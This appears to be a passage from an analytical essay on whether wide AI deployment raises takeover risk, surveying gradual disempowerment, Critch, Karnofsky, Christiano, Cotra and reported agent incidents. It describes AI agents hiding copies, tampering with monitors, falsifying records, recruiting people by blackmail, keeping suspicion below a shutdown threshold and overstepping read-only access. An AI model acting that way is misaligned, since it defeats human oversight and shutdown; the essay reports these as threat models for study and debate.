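Experiments on groups of AI agents have not shown whether perfectly aligned agents can cause harm together. In one that Großmann reviews, researchers built small organizations out of models trained to follow the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude. The organizations met business goals better than single agents did, but their solutions scored worse on ethics. Other researchers found that agents' tendency to conform could push a group toward the opposite of the position its members held by default. Changing only the order in which agents spoke could alter a group's decision. Großmann acknowledges that none of these studies established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so some of the problems may have come from flaws they already had.

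Like the naming game, though, these studies show that tests on single agents can fail to predict what a group will do, which is a good reason to test groups. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) points out that designers choose who can see whose messages, who acts first and what each agent remembers, and can vary these one at a time to find out which causes the harm. Nobody has shown that groups of well-behaved agents tend toward catastrophe. People who think they do rely on arguments about society as a whole.

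### Institutions that no longer need people

The best-known of these arguments is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. They start by observing that institutions serve people partly because institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can strike, refuse orders or leave. Countries that live on oil revenue give some idea of what happens when this need is weaker. Many of their governments have little reason to listen to citizens because they don't depend on their taxes.

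If AI systems do most jobs better and more cheaply, employers will replace people without wishing them harm. People then earn less from work, and strikes become less effective. A government can collect its revenue from automated companies and run its offices and police with AI, so it has less to fear from ignoring voters. Meanwhile, AI systems produce more of what people read and watch, which may change what people want and make it harder for them to organize. Each of these losses makes the others harder to reverse. For example, people with little money have less political influence, and a government that no longer depends on them has little reason to give them more money.

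Unlike the humanoids in Williamson's story, the assistants in this account never have to overrule anybody. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this outcome. They also conclude that the outcome could even lead to human extinction, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing it.

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) similarly argues that separate harms could combine, even in a world where no single country or company dominates and no AI agent has unlimited ambitions. Disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment and concentrated wealth could make one another worse. For example, a country whose citizens no longer trust the news may be unable to agree on how to support people who have lost their jobs. Bales claims only that a catastrophe of this kind is plausible enough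 to investigate.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests a useful test: a loss of influence counts as a catastrophe for humanity only if people have also permanently lost any realistic means of getting it back. Giving AI systems a great deal of work doesn't meet that test if people can still change the arrangement.

### Critch's companies that nobody steers

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a more concrete story about how people might lose the ability to change it. Companies start using AI to manage their staff, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another because other companies are too slow. Eventually, they can together mine, build and repair everything they need. They sell people wonderful goods at very low prices, and board members can no longer tell whether their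 companies are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time everybody realizes that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and breathable air.

Critch then retells the story with different details. In one version companies automate engineers before managers, and in another the banks keep up by automating too. The ending stays the same because competition rewards whichever company takes the next step. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and that friend hurries to catch up. It hardly matters who is in front. Fixing or shutting down one company's AI would therefore achieve little, since another company would take its place. He thinks people need to reduce the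 competitive pressure.

Critics replied that the story seems to assume misaligned AI without saying so. If each company's AI chief executive really served the shareholders, it would tell them where things were heading. If they wanted food and air, it would put as much effort into securing those as into building factories. Keeping people alive would cost a rich automated economy very little, so a company that did so should not fall far behind its competitors.

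Critch thinks the AI might well warn the board, and the board might tell it to carry on. Regular meetings with the AI would slow the company down, so the board would hold fewer, while wishing its rivals would hold more. He also treats alignment as a matter of degree. If 99.9% of what the owner wanted survived each time an AI passed a decision on to another system, only about 37% would survive a chain of a thousand such steps.

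That makes the early part of the story believable, since the companies face the same problem as the sisters. The ending is much harder to believe. A board may accept less oversight for higher profits, but its members also need breathable air, and the story doesn't explain why the boards could not agree on a limit as the danger became obvious. They would be more likely to fail if the harm were slow, disputed or mostly borne by other people.

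### Would owners, voters and honest assistants prevent it?

Tom Davidson, who also worked on the analysis of AI-enabled coups, doubts that everyone would lose influence if AI systems were aligned. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that they would still own the companies, land and machines. AI systems could invest on people's behalf. If AI systems earned wages, those wages might stay low for the reason Hanson gives, and governments could tax them.

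This is a good reply to the claim that humanity as a whole would become poor, but it offers little reassurance to people who own almost nothing. Davidson agrees, and expects wealth and power to become extremely concentrated. He guesses that an outcome where AI is aligned but all people lose power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Defenders of the gradual argument answer that people can still own something after losing control of it. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has no say in how the government spends them. Property also depends on a state that protects it. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but somebody who lives entirely on shares may have nothing to fall back on if he loses them. A critic of the comparison with the monarchy noted that English kings knew they were losing power. Charles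 I was executed after losing a war, and James II fled from an invasion. The comparison therefore fits a violent takeover at least as well as a gradual one.

Davidson's other main reply is that truthful assistants would warn people of the danger. This reply is much stronger here than in the sisters' case. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments, and they could reach an agreement more easily than millions of people could. They would also have years to do so, because the problem would develop slowly.

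But people have to want the truth. If an owner wants comfortable answers, an assistant can be obedient without being truthful. Davidson, trying to make the best case for the opposing view, imagines about twenty leading AI companies whose customers prefer assistants that play down the risk. In his scenario, people who have gained from handing over control adopt beliefs that justify it, and dismiss the warnings of more truthful assistants as biased. Some users liked OpenAI's flattering update in April 2025, which makes this easier to imagine.

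Voters could act without waiting for the companies. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes legal entities through which AI agents could be held liable, suggests that voters could ban AI from critical sectors. They could also let a company's AI operations grow only as its safety record improved, or require developers to train their models differently. Such laws would address the cause more directly than lawsuits would. In Critch's story, courts can't help because antitrust law focuses on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting excellent goods at low prices.

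Votes are most useful early in this process. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments will pay less attention to voters as governments need them less, so a law that is easy to pass while most people still have jobs may be very hard to pass later.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people would resist well before that point. He criticizes gradual scenarios for including only the feedback that makes matters worse and leaving out strikes, protests and new political parties. This is a serious weakness in the scenarios, because such resistance makes a smooth, unopposed decline unlikely. But resistance may not lead to a good outcome. Jedlička himself expects that the mere anticipation of advanced AI could cause major social conflict, and he lists people's attachment to AI among the forces that will shape what happens.

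Given these replies, it is fairly unlikely that obedient assistants alone would leave every human powerless. The replies give much weaker grounds for ruling out a world in which a few owners keep control and everyone else depends on their goodwill. Most people might hardly notice the difference in their own lives, but in the second outcome someone could still order the assistants to change course, and the assistants would obey.

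## Would wide deployment help AI systems take over?

After a takeover, AI systems would ignore an order to stop, no matter who gave it. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, described this situation in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He thinks a president who wanted to stop the systems would have no more success than a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

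Researchers have described several ways AI systems could take over, and some depend much more than others on people using AI widely. In some scenarios, the systems take over through the jobs people have given them. In others, the takeover begins inside one company, with a model no customer has ever used, so keeping assistants off the market would not prevent it.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

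Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AI systems would not have to be cleverer than people to defeat them. In his Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he supposes that systems about as able as people work together to overthrow humanity, leaving aside why they might want to. He thinks they could succeed because there would be so many of them.

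His estimate relies on the fact that training a model costs far more than running it. Engineers count computing work in FLOP, single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second. The computing power that trained the system could then run a single copy for:

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years

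The computing power used to train an AI system could run 317 million copies of it for one year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. If the training took only four months, the same machines could run nearly a billion copies at once. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and Karnofsky thinks the number of copies could quickly reach billions.

Karnofsky adapted both figures from an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra and assumed that the system would arrive around 2036. His running cost is a tenth of her central estimate. Using her running cost alone would reduce the 317 million copies to 32 million. Her central estimates for both costs imply a later arrival, and Karnofsky says they would give more copies than his own figures do.

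The training runs of the mid-2020s were much smaller. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the largest known run of 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or one two-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. If each copy needed as much computing power as he assumed, that would be enough to run about 160,000 copies for a year, roughly the workforce of one very large company.

Karnofsky's figure for the computing power needed to run a model looks more realistic. A model that uses 200 billion parameters to produce each token (a word or part of a word) needs about 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token. At 100 tokens a second, that is 4 × 10^13 FLOP per second, a little under half of what he assumed.

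Companies also own far more hardware than any one training run uses. Epoch estimated that the world's AI chips at the start of 2026 were equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, each capable of about 10^15 FLOP per second. At a third of their top speed, those chips could run about 50 million of the AI copies Karnofsky describes. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagined a "country of geniuses in a data center" with the same number of members. He warned that such a country might be the most serious national security threat in a century (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

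The chips belong to many owners and run many different models, so the 50 million is not a count of potential rebels. But companies buy a large share of the chips because customers pay for AI services. In Karnofsky's main scenario, wide deployment helps a takeover partly because the revenue pays for the hardware.

A reader who worked through Karnofsky's argument soon afterwards doubted that anyone could use so many new workers at once, since an idea for a drug, for example, still needs trials, a factory and official approval. At 2021 prices, 10^30 FLOP would also have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output. The reader still found a takeover plausible and thought Karnofsky's conclusion did not depend on the huge number of copies.

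Karnofsky also describes a takeover that starts with one copy, in a world where people let human-level AI use only a tiny share of the computers. That system might break into some servers, copy itself a few times, recruit a few people and earn money to rent more machines. Outsiders might mistake the operation for a small trading firm. Karnofsky thinks such a world might be more dangerous than one full of AI, because few other systems would be competing for the computers. This argument is less convincing than his main one, since a society that restricted AI this strictly would probably also watch who rented large amounts of computing power.

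Regardless of their number, AI systems trying to take over would need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a place where people can't switch them off. A human ally could rent a building and servers in his own name. Copies already working for a company could falsify records to make it look as if its computers were doing the company's work. Wide deployment would give the systems more potential allies and more companies to hide in.

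### A crisis that spreads through the economy

The scenario in Christiano's 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like* depends on deployment. He suggests that training could produce some systems that seek influence, since influence helps achieve many different goals. While such a system is weak, it does best by obeying, because people switch off disobedient systems and give useful ones more to do. In his scenario, these systems come to run companies, warehouses and much of policing over the years.

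In Christiano's scenario, a shock such as a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack then exposes a few systems to conditions unlike any in their training, and they misbehave. This makes conditions stranger for other systems that rely on them, and more of those fail too. Recovery is harder than after an ordinary power cut, when engineers can restart the grid piece by piece. Some of the AI systems resist because they can now do better by keeping what they control, and people no longer know how to run the economy without them.

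Widely deployed AI systems could interrupt a country's food supply by failing, which a model confined to one laboratory could not do. Assistants would not need to conspire to revolt during such a crisis. Those that would join a revolt only if it seemed likely to succeed would all see its chances improve at the same time, while the people who might stop them were busy with the disaster.

Robin Hanson was unpersuaded by this scenario, which he describes in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, on Overcoming Bias, as a form of agency failure, the economists' term for what goes wrong when someone you hire serves his own interests instead of yours. He thought it made little sense to spend heavily on the problem before anyone knew what powerful AI would look like, and compared doing so to worrying about cars in the year 1000. The comparison no longer fits well, because companies now sell AI agents to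 the public.

The comparison with hired help is still somewhat reassuring. People employ surgeons and lawyers who know far more than they do, and this seldom ruins them, partly because they can sue or replace a bad one. These protections would be much weaker if every AI assistant on the market had the same fault, or if AI assistants also did most of the courts' work.

### Why people might not switch them off

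Christiano now expects AI systems to become very numerous and capable within a few years. In his second lecture, he said that, judging by progress since 2018, the world could in four years have billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything and think far faster. They could break into computers, manipulate people, create new weapons and take control of robots. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he thinks it could be hard to get enough people to agree to a shutdown, especially if the systems disrupted those efforts.

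Dependence would make agreement harder still. Suppose a government suspects that the country's assistants are preparing a takeover. Let q be the probability that it is right, T the harm a takeover would do, and S the harm from switching off all the assistants. Switching them off is worthwhile if q × T is greater than S, or:

q > S / T

While AI assistants mostly sort mail and book dinners, shutting them down would do little harm. If a takeover would be 10,000 times as bad as a shutdown, the government should act on a suspicion of just 0.01%. Once assistants run hospitals, payments and food deliveries, a shutdown could itself kill many people. If a takeover would be only 20 times as bad as that, the government has reason to wait until it is 5% sure. Assistants planning a takeover could then avoid a shutdown much more easily, because they would only need to keep suspicion below 5%.

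If a country keeps alternatives to AI ready, it can shut AI systems down on weaker evidence of danger. For example, a shutdown disrupts a hospital less if the hospital has enough staff who can schedule operations without AI and practices doing so. But such precautions are expensive, and they look wasteful as long as nothing goes wrong.

Rivalry between countries makes it even harder to switch off AI assistants. If only one country does so, it alone bears the losses, and its rival ends up stronger. BetaKit reports that Christiano sees risks in not using powerful AI while other people, companies and nations use it. Each government may therefore wait for the other to act first, even if both consider the danger intolerable.

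Hospital directors might resist a shutdown of AI systems to protect their patients, even if no AI system had persuaded them to. Karnofsky expects hostile AI systems to recruit other people through promises, threats or blackmail. The more people rely on their AI assistants, the harder it would be to tell these recruits from people who honestly object to a shutdown.

### Takeovers that begin inside a company

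Cotra's scenario from August 2026 begins inside an AI company, out of customers' sight. Some of the company's AI agents hide copies of themselves on its machines, then tamper with the systems that should detect them. The company doesn't notice and keeps buying computing power and training better models, which the hidden group recruits. As the company hands more of its work to AI, the group gains control of how the company operates and trains its next models. By then governments and armies may depend entirely on these AI systems, so the group can seize power by force.

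Cotra expected that the most advanced agents would probably be able to set up such a hidden group within about six months, by early 2027. She did not predict a takeover by then. Christiano, who is also on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, described a similar order of events in his first lecture, in which the systems first take control of one company, then spread across the internet, take over other organizations and win human allies.

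This sequence could stop at several points. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) that agents might lose interest once they had secured their high scores, or decide that going further was too risky. The company's staff might also notice in time.

Agents skilled enough to fool a company's monitors would probably be good at the later steps too, so treating the steps as independent would understate the hidden group's chance of completing them all. For example, if the group had a 70% chance of completing each of five further steps, multiplying those chances would give only about 17%.

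AI systems may not need to practice on the public before they can outwit people. Christiano thinks a system trained entirely inside a data center could still leave people with very little chance of competing with it or controlling it (summarized in Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If he is right, keeping a model private doesn't make it harmless, and fewer outsiders could study it.

Governments could unintentionally make this kind of takeover easier. The critic of Karnofsky's estimate thought that countries racing to build AI might move their research to fortified sites with independent power supplies, which would serve a hostile AI system well as a headquarters.

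Even in Cotra's scenario, the hidden group needs outsiders to depend on AI before it can take power. Wide deployment also makes a company more valuable to capture. If the group gained control of a provider whose assistants work for ten million people, it could change every assistant's instructions as easily as the provider can, even if all the assistants had been loyal until then. It would gain no such network by capturing a provider that kept its model private.

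### A swarm that takes over the internet

On September 12, 2026, Amodei warned that in 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could seize the entire internet with a persistent botnet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that carry out an attacker's commands, often without their owners noticing. Such an attack would fall short of a takeover of humanity.

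Such a swarm would need flaws in ordinary software, not anybody's personal assistant, and OpenAI's agents have shown some ability to find such flaws. Franzen describes how they turned a nearly abandoned German programmers' wiki into a message board, with about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names. The agents were supposed to have read-only access to the internet, but the wiki accepted changes through a kind of web request they could still send.

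In May 2026, OpenAI agents also targeted RubyGems, a site where programmers share software packages, and researchers linked the agents to hundreds of malicious packages there. A package can run on the computer of anyone who installs it, so a successful attack like this could be one way to build a botnet.

AI systems that seized many computers would still be far from governing the world. The Conficker worm infected several million computers in 2008 and 2009, and governments carried on as before. A swarm of AI systems could do much more with the machines it controlled than Conficker did, but it would still need to gain lasting power over armies, police and power stations. Wide deployment would make this easier by connecting more of the economy to the internet through assistants.

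In *Some of All Fears* (2026), the columnist Andrew Sharp says the alarm had gone too far. He accepts that anxiety about AI is rational but calls the public conversation of that September "absurd and irresponsible". Amodei expected people to play down the attack on Hugging Face because nobody was hurt. He answered that a more capable swarm with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe (essay extracts in Perfil's *La carta de Amodei*, 2026). He added that less serious incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Unlike most warnings about AI, this one has a deadline of September 2027, when the 12 months end.

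### What deployment adds and what it takes away

Assistants collectively hold many passwords. If one owner in 10,000 can administer an important computer system, such as a hospital's records or a power company's controls, then 1,000 of ten million assistants work for such an owner. Without those assistants' access, a hidden group at an AI company would have to break into the systems one by one.

Deployment matters less for physical work than it might seem, at least early in a takeover. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describes an AI that can do anything a person can do remotely, including ordering materials, directing experiments and giving people instructions. A system without a body could therefore get much of its physical work done by hiring people, who might not know what they were working for.

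The later stages are harder. AI systems need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and people supply all of these, so a takeover that killed most people would soon shut down the data centers. Robots could remove this dependence, but companies would first have to deploy very large numbers of robots much more versatile than most of today's. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, and most were arms fixed in one place that repeat a few movements.

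A widely deployed model is also easier to steal. thezvi thinks no one can protect a model from a hostile government's spies if it runs in several cloud companies' data centers, on a substantial share of the world's chips. A company has some chance of protecting a model it keeps to itself. After a theft, the company could no longer switch off every copy. It would also have less freedom to slow down its own work, because the thieves might continue theirs.

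However, wide deployment also makes it much harder to keep AI misbehavior secret. Millions of owners see what their assistants do, and some complain, publish screenshots or call a lawyer. When a system is used only inside an AI company, only the staff can notice and report problems, and they may be too busy or too trusting to do so. OpenAI acknowledged the agents' use of the German wiki only after outsiders had made it public.

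Wide deployment also makes it harder for an AI system to surprise people with a new ability. If the public can use a model, banks and software companies can find out what it can do and use it to fix weaknesses in their systems before somebody exploits them. If a company keeps a much stronger model to itself, everyone else may first learn of a new ability when the model uses it in an attack.

Deployed assistants also work in more varied circumstances than the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Ten million assistants are reading different mail for different people, and at any given moment most of them have no reason to do anything unusual. They could still act together if they all received the same update or encountered the same crisis.

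Wide deployment probably makes a takeover harder to start, but also harder to stop once it has begun. A group of AI systems needs secrecy while it is weak, and secrecy is much harder to keep when millions of people might notice what the group is doing. Once it controls systems that people can't do without, it no longer needs to hide, and people's dependence on those systems makes it hard to shut down.

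The most dangerous arrangement may be one in which the public relies on assistants from a few companies while those companies use much stronger models internally. A hostile group of AI systems could grow in private among the stronger models, then use the assistants to reach everybody else. Keeping the strongest models private would not prevent this. It would help more if outsiders could inspect those models, and if the people who worked on them could not change every public assistant without someone else's approval.

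### Slow adoption and other grounds for doubt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known argument against alarm in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organizations have to rearrange their work around a new technology and are cautious where mistakes can kill people. They also argue that a system would have to perform reliably in less important jobs before anyone gave it critical ones, so one that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail early.

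The figures for 2026 give them some support, since agents still have far fewer users than chatbots. If businesses are just as slow to hand over important work to agents, the crisis in Christiano's 2019 essay is a long way off, and people will have time to correct many faults before it could happen.

Slow adoption is a much weaker reply to Cotra, because an AI company can give its own agents more work without waiting for hospitals or banks. A good record in unimportant jobs also proves little, since a system might behave well only until it has a real opportunity to do harm. And agents can attack systems that nobody entrusted to them, as they did with Hugging Face's servers. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that ordinary precautions, such as giving each system only the access it needs, can do a lot to prevent this. The attack happened partly because such precautions were not taken, which supports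 their answer, but companies will have to apply them far more reliably than OpenAI did.

Zack Korman, who works in cybersecurity and once worried about AI doom, thinks people would get several chances to stop a dangerous system. In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, the podcaster Liron Shapira asked him about a billion AI minds thinking ten times as fast as people. Korman still expected people to win, because bad things can happen without causing extinction and people can respond after each one. Shapira objected that he could not see who at the AI companies could stop everything. Korman suggested that another company might raise the alarm and the president might then order a drone strike.

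A drone strike could plausibly stop a hostile system in one data center. It would be much less useful if copies were running in another country, or in hundreds of data centers that also serve hospitals and banks. Korman's argument is therefore strongest before AI is widely deployed, although early failures are also easier to notice when many people use it. His optimism depends on people acting on warnings, but OpenAI restarted its test in July 2026 despite earlier signs of trouble.

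### How likely do people think a takeover is?

In his first lecture, Christiano said there is no quantitative model of a takeover and no set of similar past events from which to calculate its probability, so any estimate is an opinion. He thinks the chance would be roughly even if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real chance is much lower because they will be more careful. In his interview with Patel, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%.

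His earlier estimate, on AXRP in 2021, measured something different. He guessed that the possibility of failing to align AI made the future 10% or 20% worse on average, after allowing for the chance that people succeed. Since then, his views have changed most on how soon he expects the danger. thezvi quotes him as saying that his most obvious mistake was underestimating how fast AI would improve.

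Others have estimated the probability of outcomes that overlap with a takeover. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, estimated in July 2025 a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, is more optimistic. Evan Hubinger, who predicted that advanced systems would have similar aims, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* quotes his post.

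The lowest of the well-known estimates comes from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It included superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, as well as AI experts.

| Who | When | What | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament (median) | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
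| Hinton | July 2025 | Catastrophic harm within 20 years | 20% |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills everyone within a decade | Over 10% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Takeover within a year | Closer to 10% than 1% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Takeover, if companies build AI as fast as they can | About 50% |

The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 is about 0.005% a year if spread evenly over the 78 years. Christiano's figure for a takeover in the next year, taken as 10%, is about 2,000 times as high. People might survive a takeover, but if only half of all takeovers led to extinction, the gap would still be about a thousandfold.

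The superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve. They expected an AI system to reach the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about 2035, and two companies' systems did so in July 2025. This is a good reason to doubt their timing but a weaker reason to doubt their view of the danger, since they could be wrong about how soon a technology will arrive and still be right that people will keep control of it.

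None of these people gave separate probabilities for a world full of assistants and a world in which companies keep their models to themselves. How much the two should differ depends on which scenario one finds most believable. If the main danger is a crisis like the one Christiano described in 2019, most of the risk comes from wide deployment, and slowing it would help a great deal. If Cotra's scenario is likelier, a takeover could begin with no assistants in public use, and their number would mainly affect whether people could still stop it.
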